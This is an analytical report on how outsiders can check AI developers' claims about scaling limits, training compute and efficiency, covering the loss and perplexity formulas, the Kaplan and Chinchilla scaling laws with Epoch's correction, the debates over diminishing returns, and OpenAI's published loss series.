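# Checking AI developers' claims about scaling limits and efficiency

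## What developers claim and why outsiders need to check

The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make public claims about computing power. Executives say that more of it will keep producing better models, research teams report that their models needed surprisingly little, and sales pages advertise the same work at a lower cost. Investors and governments act on these claims. The companies keep private the records that would settle most of these claims, so outsiders have to check whether the figures made public by developers, suppliers, competitors and independent testers are consistent.

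### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, according to the survey *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023). Text enters and leaves the model in *tokens*, units that are often only part of a word. Developers charge business customers by the token.

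*Pretraining* is the first stage and usually the largest. Training software feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually did. After a great many adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. *Reinforcement learning (RL) training* comes later. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good results, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded behavior more likely. For GPT-4, the rewards came from human feedback, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Developers now also use coding and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

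*Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, and developers can also vary how much computing power they use for it. TIME reported that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview beat its predecessors on reasoning problems because it took more time over each one. Developers can therefore get better results by using more computing power at any of these stages, and a claim that holds for pretraining may not hold for the other two.

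The common measure in claims about scaling and efficiency is *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training or inference takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its main model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 19 years to do that, so developers spread a training run over hundreds or thousands of chips.

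To see how well pretraining is going, developers test the model on text that they kept out of the training data. For each token in the test text they note the probability *p* that the model had given to it, and calculate:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a test passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the *loss*. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is 4 here. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

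Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported similar values for real models in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He gave a loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

These values are meaningful only for a particular test text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens. If a developer splits the same passage into fewer, longer tokens, each token becomes harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Perplexity also misses some kinds of improvement. Pachocki himself points out that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A low score also doesn't prove that a model's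 answers are accurate, a caution that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about **limits** concern whether more compute still produces better models. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power improved their models by mathematically predictable amounts. In 2020 OpenAI called these regularities *scaling laws*, and developers have since spent heavily, expecting them to continue. When press reports in late 2024 suggested that the gains were shrinking, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". He did not say whether he meant loss, test scores or the commercial value of the next model, and one could easily improve without the others.

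Claims about **compute needed** do come with a number, but the difficulty is knowing what it includes. The best-known example is the claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for $5.6 million. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents this as the rental value of the chips during the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. When Wan and colleagues score companies on openness, they ask separately about the compute used for the final training run and for the whole project, including experiments. A company can answer the first question truthfully and still leave the public with a wrong idea of the project's total compute.

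The third kind of claim concerns **falling cost**, which can mean quite different things. In 2020 OpenAI calculated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, had halved every 16 months since 2012, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020). That is a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and it describes what a developer spends on training. Developers tell customers about a different cost, for instance that a new model costs 40% less per task. This claim also needs care, because the price per token and the price per task can change by different amounts. If a developer halves its price per token and the new model uses 20% more tokens on the task, the customer pays 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the old price, so the developer could truthfully advertise a cut of 50% per token or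 40% per task.

### Who gains from which answer

Developers that are raising money need investors to believe that the next, larger model will be better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in late 2024 that if his company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". TIME added that a slowdown could frighten investors across the industry. But developers do not always say what investors want to hear. In the same period, Amodei also said of the improvement in models that "it could stop at any time", a remark that *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes next to Altman's flat denial.

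Rivals with less compute have the opposite incentive. By late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist and a strong believer in scaling, was saying that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. TIME observed that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had started that June with less money and fewer chips than its competitors, and that a failure of scaling would help it compete. His years at OpenAI still make him well placed to judge. DeepSeek's claim about cost also serves its interests, since a company with restricted access to chips gains from a reputation for needing few of them.

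Companies that sell chips and data to developers also have a stake in these claims. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60%. Nvidia sells more chips if developers expect larger training runs to pay off, and news of a strong model trained cheaply can weaken that expectation. People who sell training data benefit if developers think they need more of it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months and argued that scaling alone will not fix the uneven performance of language models, and that developers will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, his first products are datasets. He may well be right, but he has a financial stake in that view.

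Some critics have their reputations at stake. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, has argued since 2022 that scaling would reach a limit, and he tends to read new statements as support for that view. In March 2026 Altman said he would bet that researchers could still find a new architecture, or basic model design, that improves on the current one as much as the current one improved on its predecessor. Marcus presented this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The words he quotes fit that reading, but they fit equally well with a belief that scaling still works and that a better design would work even better.

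Claims about compute also matter in the debate over export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The case for these controls assumes that strong models need very large amounts of compute, so a cheap Chinese model looks like evidence against them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models close to the best. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the bans on chips and had never been money, which supporters can cite as evidence that the controls work. Both sides can therefore use DeepSeek's claims, and neither has much reason to scrutinize the ones that support its case.

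Independent researchers can have ties to developers too. Kevin Klyman, a leading contributor to the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, while Google was under assessment. His co-authors say they had finalised the scores before he joined and that he took no further part.

### The end of routine disclosure

Checking used to be easier because developers published more. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3, and in 2020 it invited other laboratories to join it in publicly tracking efficiency. But when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI said it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. The GPT-4 report does include a graph of loss against compute, which shows that OpenAI had correctly predicted the model's final loss from smaller training runs. However, OpenAI rescaled the compute axis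 so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers can compare the compute used in different runs but can't tell how much any of them used.

Within the month, outsiders began using that graph to estimate the missing numbers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined it with published scaling laws and estimated that GPT-4 had on the order of 17 trillion parameters and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. That training set would have been 20 times the largest that any developer had reported, and the researchers could not explain where so much text would have come from. OpenAI's graph was based on computer code, and their method also assumes that a model predicts code about as well as it predicts ordinary language. If code is easier to predict, the calculation overestimates GPT-4's size.

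Other developers followed OpenAI. By 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the public could no longer find parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of the most resource-intensive models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The companies' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because the team kept only 9 of its 100 questions unchanged, made several others stricter and assessed a partly different set of companies. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are firmer evidence. In 2025, for instance, AI21 Labs no longer disclosed its training compute, which served as an example above.

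When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, outsiders can count its parameters and run it themselves, but the training history can remain private. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models this way, and they averaged 30 out of 100.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It found five from other developers, several of them small open-source teams, and judged four adequate. Lack of resources is therefore a poor excuse for the large companies.

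OpenAI's perplexity figures of November 2026 are a partial return to openness. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that laboratories usually treat such data as trade secrets. Pachocki published the figures in an essay to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), so the public cannot repeat the measurement. The essay also gives no model sizes or amounts of compute to compare with the losses.

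Microsoft could respond with a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it has access to OpenAI's test set and splits text into tokens the same way. Anthropic published no such figure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggests a legal reason. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors might sue over a number missing from its offering documents. He says he does not know how serious this risk is.

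Outsiders still have a good deal of evidence to work with. Some developers publish technical papers, and some release models that anyone can run and measure. All developers that sell access post their prices. Independent organisations test models and publish the scores. Chip makers report sales, data centres draw measurable amounts of power, and publicly traded companies must file accounts. Employees talk to journalists, some by name and some anonymously.

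## What scaling laws predict and what counts as diminishing returns

Anyone who says that scaling has slowed needs to say what they expected. That expectation usually comes from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data or compute. Most arguments about scaling rely on two such formulas, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022.

### The OpenAI formula

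Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. On a chart with logarithmic axes the results lay close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law. For compute, the formula is:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. C₀ depends on how the researchers split text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data.

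Increasing compute tenfold cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89. Solving k^−0.05 = 1/2 for the compute multiplier k gives k = 2²⁰, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |

The last step in the table takes 100 times the resources of the first and gains less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns in the formulas for model size and data, where each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent.

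The formula has no lower limit, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Real text is never fully predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Their method for allocating compute uses data sparingly, and at that point the predicted loss becomes lower than that amount of data could support. This is roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the AI21 Labs run in the previous section and far below what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, so there is no good reason to expect the 2020 formula to hold unchanged for today's largest models.

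### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula that does have a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
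- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A and α are fitted constants.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. B and β are fitted constants.

The researchers write the exponents as Greek letters, while other accounts call them a and b. The approximation C ≈ 6ND gives the training compute, because for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments.

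With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which had used the same training schedule for short and long runs and had relied mostly on much smaller models. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's older model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

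### How outsiders corrected the fit

DeepMind published the fitted constants but not the data behind them. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI rebuilt much of the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They converted the paper's PDF into a format that records the position and colour of every dot. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They extracted 245 training runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

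The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, while comments left in its source files gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%.

Rounding did not explain everything. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. Epoch's range, based on about 240 runs, was about 50 times wider. Because the range narrows with the square root of the number of runs, DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to get the range it published, and it had probably done fewer than 500. The published formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter, the ratio its two other methods of analysis supported.

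One of the lead authors at DeepMind then confirmed the reason. The team had averaged the errors across runs where it should have added them up, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Epoch's corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with what DeepMind did. The outsiders therefore found errors in the original formula, but their correction supported DeepMind's advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the advice holds when researchers vary the analysis. The outsiders needed only a public PDF for their reconstruction, but it can't show whether DeepMind measured the losses correctly.

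The corrected formula also shows why Chinchilla beat Gopher (figures rounded):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. The table also changes the earlier worked example. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because half of 1.974 is far below the floor. More compute can reduce only the *excess loss*, the part above the floor. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the standard derivation, in which excess loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α + β) when a developer splits compute optimally. With Epoch's constants, that exponent is 0.178. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would therefore cut the excess loss by about 34%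 but the total loss by less than 3%, where the 2020 formula predicts 11%. Someone who relied on the 2020 formula would be disappointed by a result that the 2022 formula had predicted.

The floor itself depends on the text, so OpenAI's recent figures for computer code can be well below 1.8.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use the phrase for three different things, and each needs different evidence.

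*Built-in decline* is the pattern in the tables above, where each further gain takes more compute than the last. Any power law of this kind has this pattern, so it has been present since 2020. *Shortfall* means that a new model does worse than the fitted law predicted for its compute. *Poor value* means that the improvement is worth less than it cost, whether or not the model performed as the law predicted.

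*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is mainly about built-in decline. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. With the 2020 exponent, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. He calls this poor but predictable scaling, and he is right that logarithmic charts make it look better than it is. But the 20th power depends on measuring total loss. With Epoch's constants, halving the *excess* loss takes about 49 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a million. Ord also notes that loss in the Chinchilla experiments fell more slowly than a pure power law, and treats this as even worse scaling. A floor on the loss produces the same kind of slowdown, so some of it may reflect how unpredictable text is, which no training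 method could change.

Ord doesn't conclude that scaling is a bad investment. He points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor and was visibly better. Under the 2020 formula, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%. If customers pay much more for a slightly better model, financial returns could grow faster than spending.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern uses "diminishing returns" to mean results that fall short of what scaling laws predict. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner suggested on his blog that language models faced severe diminishing returns from more data. Gwern answered in the comments on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline and planned for it. He thought that month's press reports mattered only because they hinted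 at something worse than the known laws predicted. His later note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines the term as this kind of shortfall.

He also listed the ways in which a new model could have disappointed:

- The training run might have failed technically.
- The model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than expected.
- The developer might have used only 10 times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had jumped by about 100 times.
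- The model might have predicted text as well as expected and still done no better on tests.
- It might have done better on tests and still not impressed its users.

Under the scaling law, a run with 10 times the compute would give a smaller improvement than people were used to. Only a model that predicted text less well than the law implies would be evidence against it. The reports did not contain enough detail to distinguish these two cases.

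Gary Marcus uses "diminishing returns" in more than one sense. In November 2024 he wrote in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss* that "we have in fact reached a point of diminishing returns for pure scaling". Here he meant something close to shortfall rather than built-in decline, because he was drawing a contrast with earlier years in which scaling "worked miracles", and built-in decline was present in those years too. His evidence was press reports and a rumour that he labelled as one, and he didn't compare any measured loss with a predicted one.

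Three months later, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, added that many AI companies would probably never earn back their investments, which is a claim about poor value. He also pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 still made basic mistakes despite using 15 times the compute of Grok 2. But no scaling law predicts that basic mistakes will disappear. The 2020 formula predicts a loss about 13% lower for 15 times the compute, and a model could meet that prediction and still misspell words. The mistakes are evidence against a bolder claim, made by some in the industry, that scale alone would soon produce general intelligence.

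Marcus makes a better argument in a 2022 passage he quotes in the same article. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding. The first claim has some experimental support. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports fitting the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and using it to predict larger ones. The formula describes the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the smaller and larger runs widened. Hoffmann's team had also noticed that small and large models pointed to slightly different trends. So when a new model misses its predicted loss by a little, the extrapolation may be at fault.

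Poor value is the hardest of the three to judge from a scaling curve, because the curve doesn't include prices. Lu connects the curve to value through efficiency: developers can keep paying for the same gains only if they get more and more computation from each dollar or kilowatt-hour. Suppose efficiency doubled every 16 months, the rate OpenAI once found for image recognition. A developer with a fixed yearly budget would then need about seven and a half years before the same money bought the 49-fold increase in computation that halves the excess loss. Developers have raised their budgets instead of waiting, and whether that pays off depends on how much customers will spend.

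### Why a lower loss is hard to translate into ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter little to whether an answer is right. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, a single digit might decide the result. If training raises the probability of the correct digit from 10% to 90%, the model goes from usually wrong to usually right, but the average loss over the solution falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002.

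Small gains in accuracy can also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps, so half a percentage point doubles the length of task it can finish half the time. Sinha, Arun and three co-authors make a similar argument in a preprint described in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Paper on The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). In their tests, the length of task that models could complete rose almost in proportion to model size. The calculation above is simplified, since models can sometimes correct their mistakes in real tasks.

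The improvement is also uneven. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1.3% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Nobody could have worked out that pattern from the loss. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that researchers still needed to find out whether lower loss would improve results on useful tasks.

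### What test scores show about compute

Researchers can compare compute with test scores directly, without going through loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 model versions, called *checkpoints*. About 5,000 had results on a public leaderboard, and the team tested the rest itself. Nearly all were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

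Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently because developers train them differently afterwards. So the team estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They used this instead of the highest score because outliers are common. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to these near-best scores for models from one period, and checked whether the scores of models from the next period stayed under it.

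| Benchmark | What it tests | Near-best score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Early on |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
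| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" means that a given amount of pretraining compute kept producing about the same near-best score. Scores could still improve, but developers who wanted a higher one generally needed more compute. In mathematics, however, later models scored higher with the same compute. Base models, which have had only pretraining, scored far below the near-best curve in mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that later training, including reinforcement learning, accounts for much of the difference.

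Zhang and colleagues report that the near-best score for a small model, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and the end of their data. The rise on MMLU-Pro can still be consistent with a stable curve relating scores to compute, because models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, while training it on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴. Small models can therefore improve because developers train them with more compute, which may explain part of the rise on MMLU-Pro.

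The evidence for stability covers a fairly short time. The main comparisons are between successive periods from mid-2024 to March 2025. The team's own tests extend to models released up to March 2026, and the older curves still held as upper limits for those models, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

Some of the rise in mathematics scores could come from models having seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. To check, the team compared scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with scores on an older test, MATH Level 5. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The check is little help in judging MATH Level 5 scores, because every model compared came out after that test and could have trained on its questions.

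### The claim of one to two points per tenfold compute

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, is more pessimistic. He finds that each further tenfold increase in compute raises MMLU-Pro scores by only about one to two percentage points, and concludes that scale alone will not lead to general intelligence.

His other figures do not fit that headline well. He puts a score of 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 times as much, which works out to almost seven points per tenfold increase. He also gives the curve's slope as about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶, and under 1 beyond 10²⁷. Averaged along the curve, these slopes give a gain of roughly seven points from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and two from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The headline fits only the later part of the curve, where he had no models to measure.

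Shukla also anchored the curve to only two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1. Anthropic does not publish its training compute, so Claude's position on the curve is an estimate. The companies also used different data and training methods, so compute can't explain the whole difference between the models. He uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla paper, his source, that is the exponent for the number of *parameters*. The exponent for compute is about 0.15 with DeepMind's constants and 0.18 with Epoch's. His uncertainty band varies the exponent by 25% either way, so it includes neither value.

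Even a careful fit would have flattened, because a score can't exceed 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves a model's mistakes. If it starts at 80%, its score rises to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, although the error rate halves every time. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve, which had to level off somewhere, and it does so near 95%.

A benchmark with a maximum score can still provide useful evidence if researchers look at the share of wrong answers. If a tenfold increase in compute used to halve the errors and now removes only a tenth of them, the models may be gaining less from added compute, or many of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. A harder test on which the same models score in the middle of the range can help distinguish between these explanations.

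## Whether pretraining stalled: statements compared with later data

The best way to settle whether pretraining had stalled is to compare the loss of successive models on the same text. People argued about the question from 2022 to late 2025 without that data. OpenAI published such a series in November 2026, so outsiders can now compare what people said with at least one company's record.

### What people said

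In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and "the wall" became the usual name for the idea. The idea became news in November 2024, when The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned next flagship model. Employees said that Orion was better than earlier models, but that it improved on them by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One said it might not beat its predecessors at coding. Bloomberg reported disappointment at Google and a delay at Anthropic, whose largest planned model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had not appeared.

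In the same weeks, Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery", with everyone looking for the next thing to scale, but he didn't say that progress was over. Also in this period, Altman said "there is no wall" and Amodei warned that improvement could stop at any time.

A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account, which Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarises. SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help score Sonnet's answers. This is believable because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of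 a large model's ability into a small one, it had little reason to sell the large one. SemiAnalysis also hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion, which now looks doubtful because OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman warned at the launch that the model was huge, expensive and unlikely to top benchmarks. Reviews were lukewarm, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

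GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, called it uneventful. The essay's thoughts on the path to general intelligence were drafted before the launch, and according to the essay, GPT-5 gave no reason to change them.

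Two statements from November 2025 suggested opposite answers to whether pretraining had stalled. When Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Days later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

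The last statement in the record came from Pachocki, who called the previous two years "surprisingly slow" at the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Natural20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been* takes its title from that remark. Pachocki also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to *OpenAI's chief scientist finds AI's pace surprisingly slow, promises to fix that* from TokenFeed, an unsigned news feed.

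### OpenAI's loss figures

Seven months later, Pachocki published the figures behind that remark, which are each model's loss on the sample of internal code that OpenAI keeps for testing. OpenAI's essay charts the results, and the Japanese news article *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists all 14 values. The dates of the public models are roughly their release dates, which can be many months after pretraining.

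| Date | Model | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | −0.073 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | −0.004 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | −0.005 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | −0.028 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | +0.026 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | −0.009 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | −0.005 |
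| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | −0.017 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | −0.023 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | −0.020 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | −0.045 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | −0.022 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | −0.029 |

The loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The second decline was about 15 times as fast as the first, and nearly twice as fast as the decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

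thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The shared rows support him. OpenAI gives one value for GPT-4o and o1, although o1 was much better at mathematics. He also says that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly, which is too loose. GPT-4.5 is level with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 is ahead of it by 0.028, more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

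GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could lower the loss with a larger model in early 2025, but OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss. This made commercial sense because reinforcement learning was giving more improvement for the money, and very large models were expensive to serve on the chips then available. According to press accounts from December 2025, another reason was that OpenAI had run into trouble with a newer pretraining method and was fixing it. The chart doesn't show which of these reasons explains the change, but it does rule out a permanent limit at a loss of around 0.9, since later models went well below it.

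It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. The floor for this text must be below 0.732, because a model has reached that value. GPT-4's loss of 0.913 was therefore at least 0.181 above the floor. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which is roughly what outsiders assume, the exponent from Epoch's corrected Chinchilla formula implies that this excess should fall by about 34%. That would put GPT-4.5's loss at 0.852 or lower. Its actual loss of 0.876 looks like a shortfall, but the exponent comes from experiments on other text, and the two models split text into tokens differently.

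### The dispute over the figures

A model's *tokenizer* splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. As thezvi notes, OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's 0.913 would become 0.913 / 0.97 = 0.941 on the new scale. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would double to 0.053, and GPT-4.5's apparent shortfall would shrink from 0.024 to 0.005 if the floor is exactly 0.732. With a lower floor, more of the shortfall would remain.

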